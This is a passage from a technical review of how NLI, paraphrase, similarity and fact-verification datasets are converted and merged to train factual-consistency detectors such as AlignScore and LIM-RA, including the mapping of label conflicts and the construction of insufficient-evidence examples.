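A model might learn to recognise altered summaries by their clumsy wording, without comparing them with a document. In one altered summary, swapping two dates produced a conference call "on 2025" about notes due on "26 August". Yin and colleagues tested for such clues by training a model on the hypotheses alone, and on the first version of the data it did better than it should have without the documents.

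The dataset includes two kinds of pair added so that altered and original summaries appear equally often under both labels. In one, the premise is an altered summary with an extra sentence and the hypothesis is the same altered summary without it, so the label is entailed. In the other, the premise is an altered summary and the hypothesis is the original, so the label is not entailed. With these pairs added, a model that read only the hypothesis reached an F1 of 22.0% on the test set, compared with 19.9% for random guessing and 61.2% for a RoBERTa model that read both texts.

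That result is hard to reconcile with Utama and colleagues' finding that a model given only DocNLI's hypotheses reached 78% accuracy on a roughly balanced sample. If their sample contained few of the added pairs, clumsy wording would again have revealed the label. Anyone who uses a subset of DocNLI should therefore repeat the hypothesis-only test on it.

To see whether the data helped with other tasks, Yin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on DocNLI or MNLI and tested it without further training. One test was a version of FEVER that merged the refuted and NEI labels. The other was MCTest, a two-part set of multiple-choice questions about fictional stories written at a children's level.

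| Training data | FEVER, two labels | MCTest-160 | MCTest-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 86.6% | 75.4% | 70.7% |
| DocNLI | 88.8% | 90.0% | 85.8% |

The gain on FEVER is small, and because the labels were merged, the test could not show whether the model distinguishes refuted claims from unsettled ones. The gain on MCTest is much larger, probably because the model had already learned from DocNLI's SQuAD pairs to reject wrong answers. Yin and colleagues did not test summary consistency because they thought improvement on tasks already represented in DocNLI would be unsurprising. Utama and colleagues later tested it and found that DocNLI barely helped.

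### Sentences that are not paraphrases

Paraphrases entail each other, so the positive examples in a paraphrase dataset convert easily to entailment. The negative examples are harder to interpret, because two sentences can fail to be paraphrases in several ways.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Most pairs made by swapping words within a sentence were not paraphrases, while about 95% of those made by translating a sentence into German and back were. Five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning, and the final data kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Zhang and colleagues then created more pairs by combining these judgements. If a sentence has the same meaning as its back-translation but not as its word-swapped version, then the back-translation and the word-swapped version also differ in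 meaning.

PAWS opens with the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The two phrases are plainly not paraphrases, but their NLI label depends on how a reader turns them into statements. If the first means that such flights exist, it neither entails nor contradicts that there are flights in the other direction, so the label is neutral. If both phrases describe the route of one particular flight, the label is contradiction.

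Other PAWS pairs are less ambiguous. In one, a ship called Taunton Castle was in Rio de Janeiro on 1 August and in Penang on 31 October, and the altered sentence swaps the ports. A ship can't be in both places on the same day, so the sentences contradict. Another pair swaps the names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched". Both versions could happen in the same fight, so the pair is neutral unless the reader assumes a single punch.

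A sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it. "In 1953 the museum bought a portrait by Rembrandt" entails "In 1953 the museum bought a painting by Rembrandt", but the second does not entail the first, because the painting might be a landscape. A rater could reasonably decide that the two differ in meaning. A conversion that treats every non-paraphrase as not entailed would then give the wrong label when the portrait sentence is the premise.

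*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) notes that PAWS does not explicitly take inference into account. PAWS raters judged only whether the sentences were paraphrases, so the data does not show how common one-way entailment is. One-way entailment is probably uncommon among the word-swapped pairs, where the usual change is to exchange two names or descriptions.

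PAWS is still useful for testing whether a detector is sensitive to word order, which is how *TRUE* uses it. Training on PAWS can teach a model that shared words do not guarantee entailment, but not when to choose neutral over contradiction.

### Questions that are not duplicates

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains over 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. The company wanted a single page for each distinct question, so each pair is labeled as duplicate or not. In Quora's example, a question asking for the most populous US state has the same intent as one asking which state has the most people. To supply more negatives, Quora added pairs of "related questions" that are on similar topics but not equivalent.

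Neither neutral nor contradiction fits these negatives. A question asserts nothing, so it is neither true nor false and nothing can contradict it. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, one pair labelled as not duplicate consists of a question about how to meet new people on Skype and another about the best way to meet new people. The second question is broader, but it does not contradict the first.

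The 12,665 pairs in PAWS made from QQP have the same problem. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" differ in meaning, but the answer to both may be yes.

How Quora assigned the labels is unclear. Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity*, found no detailed account and suspects a mixture of human and automated decisions. He cites an earlier check in which an independent reviewer relabelled 200 pairs and agreed with the original label on 83.5%. QQP's negative labels are therefore somewhat uncertain, and they also do not indicate whether one text supports another.

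QQP positives also encourage models to rely on shared words. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85%.

### Low similarity scores

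STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, uses a score from 0 to 5 instead of labels. Cer, Diab and colleagues assembled it in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017) from earlier similarity datasets covering news, image captions and online forums. For data annotated by crowdworkers, the score is the average of five ratings. The annotation scale has an example for each level, so the scores can be compared with NLI labels. The table paraphrases three of these examples.

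| Score | First sentence | Second sentence | Relation of the second to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two boys are playing video games on a couch. | Two boys are playing a video game. | Entailment |
| 2 | In groups, the birds flew out of the nest. | The birds all flew into the nest. | Contradiction, if they describe the same flight |
| 0 | A black dog runs through snow. | A racing driver drives through mud. | Neutral, unless they describe the same scene |

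An STS-B score of zero means that the sentences are completely dissimilar, and usually unrelated. The birds flying in opposite directions score higher because the sentences share a subject and an action. Treating low scores as contradictions would therefore make the dog and the racing driver more contradictory than the birds. The dog and the driver would be a contradiction under SNLI's same-photo rule, but STS-B annotators were not asked to imagine that both sentences described the same photo.

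Similarity also doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. The sentence about two boys on a couch entails the shorter sentence, but if the order is reversed, the label is neutral because the couch becomes an unsupported detail. Both orders would have the same similarity score of 4.

A cut-off does not solve the problem. On the scale, a score of 3 means roughly equivalent, with "some important information differs/missing", which puts conflicting and absent information in the same category. Theron counted scores of at least 3 as similar and lower ones as dissimilar. One of his dissimilar pairs is "china stocks close mixed friday" and "chinese stocks close higher midday friday". Stocks could have been higher at midday and mixed at the close, so the second headline does not necessarily contradict the first.

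### Labels that can be recovered

The table lists what a negative means under each dataset's rules and whether the dataset's labels distinguish neutral from contradiction. For STS-B, "negative" means a low score.

| Dataset | Original labels | Meaning of a negative | Can neutral and contradiction be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | The hypothesis might be true of the photo, or is definitely false of it | Yes |
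| MNLI | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | The hypothesis might be correct about the situation, or is definitely incorrect | Yes |
| FEVER | Supported, refuted, NEI | Evidence rules the claim out, or Wikipedia does not settle it | Yes, but NEI claims have no recorded evidence |
| VitaminC | Supported, refuted, NEI | One version of a sentence contradicts the claim or leaves it open | Yes |
| SciFact | Supported, refuted, NEI | An abstract contradicts the claim or does not settle it | Yes |
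| HoVer | Supported, not-supported | The evidence refutes the claim or does not settle it | No |
| FEVEROUS | Supported, refuted, NEI | The claim would mislead a reader of the evidence, or remains unsettled | Partly, because some refuted claims are strictly neutral |
| AVeriTeC | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | The claim is false or very unlikely, unsettled, disputed or misleading | Partly, because refuted can include unlikely claims and the fourth label can include entailed ones |
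| DocNLI | Entailed, not entailed | The premise does not entail the hypothesis | Only for the ANLI pairs, by returning to ANLI's labels |
| PAWS | Paraphrase, not paraphrase | The sentences differ in meaning | No, and some negatives may be entailed |
| QQP | Duplicate, not duplicate | The questions have different intents | No, because questions assert nothing |
| STS-B | Score from 0 to 5 | The sentences share little meaning | No |

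## Merging datasets into one set of labels

To train one model on several datasets, researchers usually convert the labels to a shared set. Going from three labels to two is easy, because neutral and contradiction both become not-entailed. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) does this to test three-label models on two-label datasets. The reverse is harder, because the not-entailed label does not show whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis or is neutral toward it.

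Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, converted two-label datasets to three labels to train LIM-RA, a detector with a separate no-evidence label. Within each dataset, they gave every negative example the same label, either contradicted or no-evidence. As a result, LIM-RA learned to label many claims as contradicted when the source only fails to support them. LIM-RA still beat earlier detectors, but on benchmarks that can't reveal this mistake.

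### AlignScore's three kinds of label

LIM-RA is a revision of AlignScore, whose training data comes from seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase detection, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Wang and colleagues say that AlignScore turns every example into a context and a claim but keeps three kinds of label. Some datasets have a binary label (aligned or not aligned), others have a three-way label (aligned, neutral or contradiction), and similarity datasets have a score from 0 to 1. Because the binary labels are kept, nobody has to decide whether a "not aligned" example is neutral or a contradiction.

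To check a text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text into sentences. It then applies Falke's formula to the "aligned" probabilities from the three-way output, with chunks in place of source sentences. LIM-RA scores texts the same way.

### A smaller, cleaner training set

AlignScore trains on up to 500,000 examples from each dataset, 4.7 million in all, which takes five days on eight GPUs. Wang and colleagues suspected that much of this data was poor. They removed four datasets that did not improve results, including MS MARCO and WikiHow. They also dropped examples with contexts of 512 tokens or more, because the model would cut off the end of a longer context and might lose the sentence that supports the claim.

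The question-answering data needed more work. AlignScore uses a language model to combine each question and answer into a statement. These statements were often bad, and joining the question to the answer worked better. Many of these datasets lack wrong answers, so AlignScore creates them by hiding the right answer in the passage and having a T5 model guess it. The guess is often correct, so some supported claims are labeled as negative examples. Wang and colleagues removed guesses that were too similar to the true answer.

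They then kept the first 20,000 examples from each dataset, for a total of 452,000. They had tried totals from 123,000 to 4 million. DeBERTa, the model they chose for LIM-RA, did best with 452,000, and RoBERTa did best with 1.6 million.

Finally, they added about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers. AlignScore had given 0.97 to a claim that changed Archduchess Marie Louise's name to "Mari Louze", and only 0.02 to a correct claim that wrote "2,000 ft" as "2000 ft". To make the new examples, they had a language model change or rephrase such details in DocNLI claims. Adding these examples raised AUC on held-out examples of the same kind from 64.0% to 84.8% for names and from 88.0% to 91.8% for numbers.

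### How LIM-RA assigns the missing labels

LIM-RA has a single output with three classes: aligned, no-evidence and contradiction. The table shows the conversions that the paper specifies.

| Dataset | Original label or score | LIM-RA's label |
|---|---|---|
| DocNLI | Not entailed | Contradiction |
| PAWS | Not paraphrase | Contradiction |
| QQP | Not duplicate | No evidence |
| STS-B | 0.45 or higher | Aligned |
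| STS-B | From 0.3 to below 0.45 | No evidence |
| STS-B | Below 0.3 | Contradiction |

Wang and colleagues write that they mapped negatives to contradiction "in most of the cases", but they do not list the other datasets or explain their choices. If the rule also covers question answering, a wrong answer is labeled a contradiction even when the passage does not answer the question.

The clearest conflict involves ANLI. Yin and colleagues merged its neutral and contradiction labels in DocNLI, and LIM-RA labels all the merged pairs as contradictions. LIM-RA also starts from a DeBERTa model already trained on ANLI and four other three-label NLI datasets. Fine-tuning on DocNLI therefore teaches the model to reverse some of its earlier, correct answers. Any neutral ANLI pair that is also added directly to the training data would appear there with both labels.

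Wang and colleagues do not report how many conflicting pairs they used. ANLI supplies 162,865 of DocNLI's 942,314 training pairs, or about 17%. If the first 20,000 examples had the same composition, about 3,500 would come from ANLI, and only the neutral ones would conflict. The real number could be higher, because ANLI's short premises pass the 512-token filter and many news articles don't.

Wang and colleagues' description of DocNLI's claims as single sentences also suggests a higher number. In DocNLI, the hypotheses from ANLI and SQuAD are single sentences, while those from news summaries usually have several. If the description fits the examples they used, about three-quarters of those examples could be from ANLI.

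Assuming that Wang and colleagues divided the original STS-B ratings of 0 to 5 by five, the pair of sentences about birds flying out of and into a nest scores 0.4 and falls in the no-evidence bin. The pair about the dog in the snow and the racing driver in the mud scores 0 and becomes a contradiction. These labels should be swapped if both bird sentences describe the same flight and the dog and driver are in different scenes.

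The top bin is also too broad. It starts at 2.25 on the original scale, so it includes pairs rated 3, which may differ in important information. It also includes the pair about two boys and their video game in both orders, although only one order is an entailment. The total damage is probably small, because STS-B has fewer than 6,000 training pairs.

The bins treat neutral as the midpoint between entailment and contradiction. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes two reasons an annotator might choose neutral. The annotator may see no strong reason for either of the other labels, or strong reasons for both. Neither is the same as moderate similarity. Binning makes more sense for a dataset such as JOCI, whose ratings measure how likely the hypothesis is given the premise. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* maps JOCI's lowest rating to contradiction, its highest to entailment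 and the three between to neutral.

The choice for PAWS is easier to defend, because swapping two names often produces a contradiction. But it is probably wrong for pairs such as the two versions of Jerry and Tom's fight. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) faced the same problem in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge." The actor may have helped the judge too, which suggests a neutral label, but there is also a hint in the premise that he didn't. They found so many unclear cases that they gave their test set, HANS, only two labels.

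PAWS and QQP can also conflict. If the training mix includes the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, two questions with different meanings are labeled contradiction when they come from PAWS and no-evidence when they come from QQP.

### When the labels match but the assumptions don't

Merging datasets can cause problems even when they all use the same three labels. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) trained a T5 model on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, VitaminC and a version of FEVER in NLI format. They tested it on RefNLI, a set of claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia pages other than the one with the known evidence. One pair combines a claim about coal in Wales with a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place. The correct label is neutral, but an earlier RoBERTa model had predicted contradiction.

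The table shows some of the training mixes. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that were correct.

| Training data | Neutral recall | Contradiction recall | Contradiction precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 53.9% | 92.4% | 15.8% |
| All except SNLI | 63.8% | 90.9% | 17.4% |
| All except MNLI | 71.9% | 90.9% | 22.3% |
| All except VitaminC | 47.4% | 92.4% | 14.1% |
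| SNLI only | 22.0% | 93.9% | 8.4% |
| ANLI only | 67.0% | 90.9% | 19.0% |
| VitaminC only | 67.4% | 83.3% | 19.6% |

These percentages imply that the model trained on all five datasets predicted contradiction about 387 times and was right 61 times. Removing MNLI or SNLI improved the results, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that models learn to treat both sentences as describing the same thing. Removing VitaminC made the results worse.

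The error rates are not typical of ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built the test from pairs that the RoBERTa model had labeled as entailed or contradicted. A similar model had therefore already misclassified every neutral example. The comparison between training mixes still suggests that NLI models already tend to mistake unrelated text for contradiction, and LIM-RA's treatment of low STS-B scores would reinforce that tendency.

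### What LIM-RA's results can show

Wang and colleagues compared versions of the detector on three benchmarks: SummaC's, *TRUE*, and SummEdits, in which a language model introduced errors into correct summaries. The table gives the average AUC.

| Model | Already trained on NLI? | Further training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | None | 71.6% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | None | 82.1% |
| AlignScore (RoBERTa) | No | 4.7 million examples | 83.2% |
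| DeBERTa | No | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.8% |
| RoBERTa | No | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0% |
| LIM-RA (DeBERTa) | Yes | The same, plus altered names and numbers | 86.4% |

Without further training, the DeBERTa NLI model came within 1.1 points of AlignScore. Training on the cleaned data then added 3.9 points, and the altered names and numbers added another 0.4. Much of LIM-RA's performance therefore comes from its starting model.

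LIM-RA's lead over AlignScore also varies by benchmark, from 4.7 points on SummaC and 4.0 on SummEdits to only 0.8 on *TRUE*. Without one dataset, SummEval, AlignScore would be about half a point ahead on *TRUE*. Wang and colleagues also ran AlignScore without its usual text clean-up, such as capitalising the first letter, so it scored lower than in its published results.

None of these comparisons varies the label mapping. The ablation shows that the whole recipe works, but a different mapping might have done better or worse. The benchmarks have only two labels, and LIM-RA's score is its "aligned" probability, so its AUC does not depend on how it divides the remaining probability between the two negative classes. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the two classes, so it does not show whether LIM-RA's no-evidence label is reliable.

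### One merged negative class

The simplest alternative is to give the model only two labels, as Utama and colleagues did when they added DocNLI and other datasets to MNLI. This removes the conflict over ANLI's neutral pairs, because neutral and contradiction both become not-entailed.

Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) used the same approach in *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* to combine five NLI datasets with 28 datasets for tasks such as detecting topics, emotions and spam. The text to classify became the premise, and each category became a hypothesis such as "This text is about economy." To create negatives, they paired each text with a randomly chosen wrong category. It is often unclear whether a text about tariffs contradicts the claim that it is about welfare or leaves it open, and merging the contradiction and neutral labels removes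 the need to decide.

Adding the datasets improved average performance by 9.4% over NLI data alone on tasks the model had not seen in training, although performance fell on a few tasks. Laurer and colleagues tested classification of short texts, so the size of the gain may be different for consistency detection.

Merging the two negative labels might lose useful information, since the model no longer learns how they differ. McCoy and colleagues compared training on MNLI with the two negatives merged and training with all three labels, then merging the predictions. The results on HANS were similar. However, most models scored below 10% on the HANS examples that were not entailed, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

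A merged class therefore suits a detector that only has to accept or reject claims, but not one with a no-evidence label.

### Separate outputs

A model can instead have several output layers, often called heads, on top of shared internal layers. AlignScore uses a different head for each kind of label. DocNLI's negatives can then train the binary head and improve the shared layers without giving the three-way head false labels.

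*tasksource* (Sileo, 2023) extended this idea to several hundred tasks. Each task has its own output layer, but tasks with identical labels share most of that layer's weights. This can be a problem for fact verification, because FEVER and FEVEROUS have the same label names but different rules for "refuted", and matching names alone would hide that difference.

The main drawback is that two-label data trains the three-way output only indirectly. If the three-label data consists of short sentences and the two-label data of long documents, the model's three-way predictions may still be inaccurate on long documents.

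LIM-RA's ablation roughly compares a fixed label mapping with separate outputs. A RoBERTa model trained on the cleaned data with the fixed mapping reached 84.1%, compared with 83.2% for AlignScore, which is also a RoBERTa model but uses separate outputs. The training data also differed in cleaning and amount, so the mapping may have contributed nothing to the gain.

### Relabelling the negatives

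Another option is to relabel each negative example as either neutral or a contradiction. The original labels are available for the ANLI part of DocNLI, but a person or a model would have to label each of the remaining pairs.

Human relabelling is expensive, and annotators may disagree about which negatives are contradictions, as they did for HoVer. Annotators should therefore be able to mark an example as undecided.

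Researchers in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a picture, have a method that takes less work. Their datasets also have conflicting labels, since one may label a pickup as a car and another as a truck. In *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022) used models trained on other datasets to select a more precise label from those the original label allows.

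A three-label NLI model could relabel DocNLI's "not entailment" examples as neutral or contradiction by comparing only its probabilities for those two labels. If it gives an example 0.6 for entailment, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, the new label would be neutral, because the dataset already rules out entailment. The new labels would contain the model's mistakes, including the false contradictions that Chen and colleagues found. A large language model might do better, but someone would still need to check a sample by hand.

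### A loss that accepts either negative

The last option is to train the model without choosing between the two labels. A loss is the quantity that training reduces. For an example with a known label, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. For an example known only to be not entailed, the loss can use the combined probability of both negatives:

L = −log(p_neutral + p_contradiction)

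The model is then penalised only for the probability it gives to entailment. Bevandić and colleagues use the general form of this loss for image segmentation, adding the probabilities of all the classes that a broad label could refer to. Examples with three-way labels keep the usual loss.

The effect is clearest in the gradients with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Training lowers a logit with a positive gradient and raises one with a negative gradient. For the usual loss, each logit's gradient is its class's probability, minus 1 if that class is the label. For the either-negative loss, the gradient for entailment is its probability, and the gradient for each negative class is its probability minus its share of the combined negative probability.

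The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the correct label is neutral and the model already gives it the highest probability, but the mapping labels the example a contradiction.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with a "contradiction" label | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Gradient with the either-negative loss | 0.2 | −0.175 | −0.025 |

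For neutral, the last figure is 0.7 − 0.7/0.8, or −0.175. The "contradiction" label sharply lowers neutral and raises contradiction even more, although the model was right. The either-negative loss raises both slightly.

The gradient for the entailment logit is 0.2 in both cases, so a wrong choice between the negative labels has the same direct effect on that logit as the right one. The wrong choice mainly damages the model's ability to tell the negative labels apart. This may help to explain how LIM-RA could do well on two-label benchmarks despite its mapping.

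The two losses can still change the entailment probability differently, because it depends on all three logits. If each logit moves by the amount of its gradient, the either-negative loss lowers the entailment probability from 0.20 to 0.15, while the "contradiction" label raises it to 0.22 because the neutral logit falls so far. Repeated steps with either loss would eventually push this example's entailment probability towards zero. But training a real model changes internal features that examples share, so wrong labels could also affect how it recognises entailment in other texts.

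The either-negative loss reinforces whichever negative label the model already rates as more probable. In the example, the same step raises neutral from 7 times as probable as contradiction to about 8 times. That helps here, but if the model wrongly rated contradiction higher, the loss would strengthen the error. The loss also can't teach the model to distinguish the two negatives if every example allows both, so the mix needs enough data with three labels.

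It also doesn't fix examples where "negative" doesn't mean "not entailed". A PAWS pair labeled negative, but in which one sentence entails the other, would still teach the model to reject a supported claim. QQP's questions and STS-B's scores don't fit the loss at all, so leaving them out or giving them their own outputs would be safer.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare these options for consistency detection with the same model and data. The best evidence that the either-negative loss can work comes from work on images.

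Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels*, took a fully labelled set of street scenes and merged cars, buses and trucks into a single class in half of the images. In the other half, they merged cars, bicycles and motorcycles. They then trained the same model in several ways and measured how well its predicted regions overlapped with the true ones.

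| Training method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Ignore pixels with merged labels | 58.7% |
| Treat each merged label as a separate class | 71.4% |
| Accept any class the merged label allows | 74.3% |
| Use the original full labels | 76.2% |

Training with this loss recovered most of the class distinctions hidden by merging. The model learned to recognise cars, which never had their own label, because they were the only vehicle type included in both merged classes. DocNLI has no such overlap because all its negatives have the same two possible labels, so an NLI model would depend more on its three-label training data.

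In the 2022 study, Bevandić and colleagues trained on three pairs of datasets with different labels. Average overlap across the six sets of results was about 49% with separate outputs, 50.1% with model-made labels and 50.5% with the loss. The differences are small, and which of the last two did better varied by dataset. According to the 2021 paper, a similar loss had failed to help in object detection, perhaps because the uncertain class there was a catch-all background. Neutral is also something of a catch-all, so the loss may not help with text even though it helped with street scenes.

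The same experiment would be straightforward for NLI. A researcher could take VitaminC, keep all three labels on part of the data and replace neutral and contradiction with "not entailed" on the rest. They could then train one model with every "not entailed" example mapped to contradiction, and others with separate outputs, model-made labels or the either-negative loss. They could also train a model on the original labels to find the best achievable result. Because the true labels are known, they could measure recall for neutral and contradiction separately, as well as the effect on entailment.

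## Building examples of insufficient evidence

Separate outputs and the either-negative loss both need some examples reliably labeled neutral. SNLI's workers wrote neutral hypotheses to fit a given premise, but fact verification usually starts with the claim. The NEI (not enough information) label then applies to the claim paired with particular evidence, so someone has to choose evidence that doesn't settle the claim.

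The same claim can get different labels depending on how a dataset is labeled when the search misses evidence. *Team Papelo* (2019) describes two datasets that pair each FEVER claim with five retrieved sentences. In one, a claim that Wikipedia supports or refutes keeps its original label even if the search missed the annotated evidence. In the other, such a claim becomes NEI if the search missed that evidence.

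The choice of evidence also affects what a model learns. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models on NEI claims whose evidence was only a placeholder. The models recognised every placeholder in the test, but they never predicted NEI when the evidence was a real, related passage that did not settle the claim.

### Five ways to choose the evidence

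The table applies five constructions to an invented claim, "The drug tested in the Oslo trial prevents hip fractures."

| Construction | Evidence | Cue that a model might use |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "No evidence available." | The text is very short and always the same |
| Random passage | An abstract about fin growth in zebrafish | The topics don't match |
| Retrieval miss | An abstract about a drug trial in Bergen that measured wrist fractures | Many shared words, which wrongly suggest support |
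| Non-supporting sentence from the cited document | "The Oslo trial enrolled 2,000 women over 70." | The right source, which also wrongly suggests support |
| Missing step | "Drug A prevents hip fractures", without the sentence that identifies Drug A as the one in the Oslo trial | Half of the claim is confirmed |

Placeholders and random passages are easy because a model can label them correctly without working out what the evidence establishes. The other three are hard because the evidence is close to the claim. Qiu and colleagues used BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, to find their retrieval misses. They also tested a third easy construction, which takes non-supporting sentences from predictable positions in a document.

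Some systems treat all insufficient evidence as easy to recognise. *AMREx* (2024) describes a fact-checker that averages its verdicts on the individual pieces of evidence and labels the claim NEI when the average falls in the middle of the range. The stated assumption is that insufficient evidence resembles the claim less closely, without strongly contradicting it. Retrieval misses don't fit this assumption, because the search picks them for their resemblance to the claim.

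A different risk with hard examples is that the evidence may actually be sufficient. Thorne and colleagues report that FEVER's annotators found only 72% of the evidence sentences that experts found with no time limit, so a retrieved sentence missing from the annotations may still support or refute the claim. Two people checked 250 of Qiu's candidate hard examples and found that the evidence supported the claim in 14 cases and refuted it in 13.

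### Testing models on other constructions

Qiu and colleagues built their main datasets from SciFact's scientific claims. Each version of the test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and only the evidence for the NEI examples changes between versions. They trained DeBERTa on one construction at a time and tested each resulting model on all of them. The table gives NEI-F1, the F1 score for the NEI class.

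| Training construction | Placeholder | Predictable position | Random passage | Retrieval miss | Cited document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random passage | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Retrieval miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited document | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

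The model trained on placeholders failed even on random passages, so it treated unrelated text as settling the claim. Qiu and colleagues repeated the placeholder training five times each with DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers. All 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both hard constructions.

Evidence length probably explains much of the pattern. The placeholders are two tokens long. The published averages imply that evidence from predictable positions is about 22 tokens, compared with about 180 for random passages and 265 for evidence that supports or refutes a claim. A model that had learned to label short evidence as NEI would do well in the first two columns and fail in the other three.

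Qiu and colleagues also tested 114 hand-checked cases in which the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the evidence that settles the claim. After placeholder training, DeBERTa recognised 89.8% of them. This looks like an exception to the explanation above, but it fits because the evidence in these cases averages only 24 tokens. SciBERT recognised none after the same training, so the models may differ in how short a text must be before they label it insufficient.

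A model can also reach high recall on these cases by answering NEI to almost everything. RoBERTa and SciBERT probably did this after training on predictable positions. They labelled all 114 cases correctly, but when they were given evidence that did settle the same claims, they were right less than 1% of the time.

### The hand-checked hard cases

Of the 250 candidates, 223 were true NEI examples, and 195 of those were hard. Most of the hard examples shared claims with the training or development data, which left 54 for testing. The table shows how DeBERTa classified them.

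| Training construction | NEI (correct) | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Predictable position | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |
| Random passage | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Cited document | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Retrieval miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |

After placeholder training, the model assigned NEI an average probability of 1.3% on these cases. It usually labeled the claim as supported, which is the worst mistake for a consistency detector because an unsupported claim then passes the check.

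Mixing constructions helped. Recall was 0.178 with a mixture of the three easy constructions, 0.770 with a mixture of retrieval misses and cited documents, and 0.915 with a balanced mixture of all five. Even the balanced model had a higher NEI-F1 on the easy constructions (about 0.90) than on the hard ones (about 0.80). The mixtures may also have contained more training examples than the single constructions, in which case variety would not explain all of the improvement.

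### A language model before and after fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. With prompting alone, it recognised 52 of the 54 hard cases, a recall of 0.963. After fine-tuning on placeholders, its recall on them fell to 0.011. It still scored 1.000 on placeholders, so testing only on those would not have revealed the drop.

The prompted result looks better than it is because all 54 cases are NEI, so a program that always answered NEI would have a recall of 1.000. On the main test sets, where 34.5% of examples are NEI, the prompted model answered NEI 45.3% of the time. It labeled only 9.3% of claims as refuted, although 22.6% were, and its F1 for refuted claims was 0.532.

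Fine-tuning on the balanced mixture lowered recall on the hard cases to 0.856 but corrected the bias. The model then answered NEI 34.3% of the time, and its F1 for refuted claims rose to 0.795. Despite its lower recall, this model is better for a detector that must distinguish refuted claims from NEI claims.

Every training set in this experiment had the same 294 NEI claims, so the differences came from the evidence, not the amount of data. The mixture of hard constructions reached a recall of 0.900, slightly higher than the balanced mixture, whereas the balanced mixture had been clearly better for DeBERTa. Including some hard examples seems to matter more than the exact mix.

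*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models made the opposite error, tending to answer rather than abstain when the evidence was insufficient. It also reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

### How far the results reach

A test with 54 cases can show that recall has fallen to zero, but it can't rank training sets that produce similar recall. The 95% interval for the recall of 0.691 after retrieval-miss training runs from 0.593 to 0.790, which easily includes the 0.679 for cited documents.

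The evidence from outside science is more limited. On HoVer, Qiu and colleagues removed one required fact from the evidence for each NEI example. A model trained on placeholders scored 0.000 on these examples, while one trained on examples with missing steps scored 0.835. For example, the placeholder model gave "supported" a probability of 98% for the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby tournaments, even though a supporting fact was missing. A simple word-frequency classifier failed in the same way on FEVER. Nobody checked by hand whether the evidence in these HoVer and FEVER examples was insufficient.

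The study includes no summaries. A summary normally shares its topic with its source, so its unsupported claims should resemble the hard constructions, and placeholder training would probably fail on them too. Detectors that split the source, such as SummaC, are a partial exception because their NLI models also need to recognise irrelevant text.

### How FEVER's NLI version fills the gap

FEVER provides no evidence for NEI claims, so Thorne and colleagues tried pairing each claim with either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. The model trained on random sentences was more accurate (88.0% against 80.8%) when the test supplied the annotated evidence for supported and refuted claims. It was slightly less accurate (50.4% against 52.1%) when the system had to find its own evidence. It often misclassified related but uninformative evidence as supporting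 or refuting the claim.

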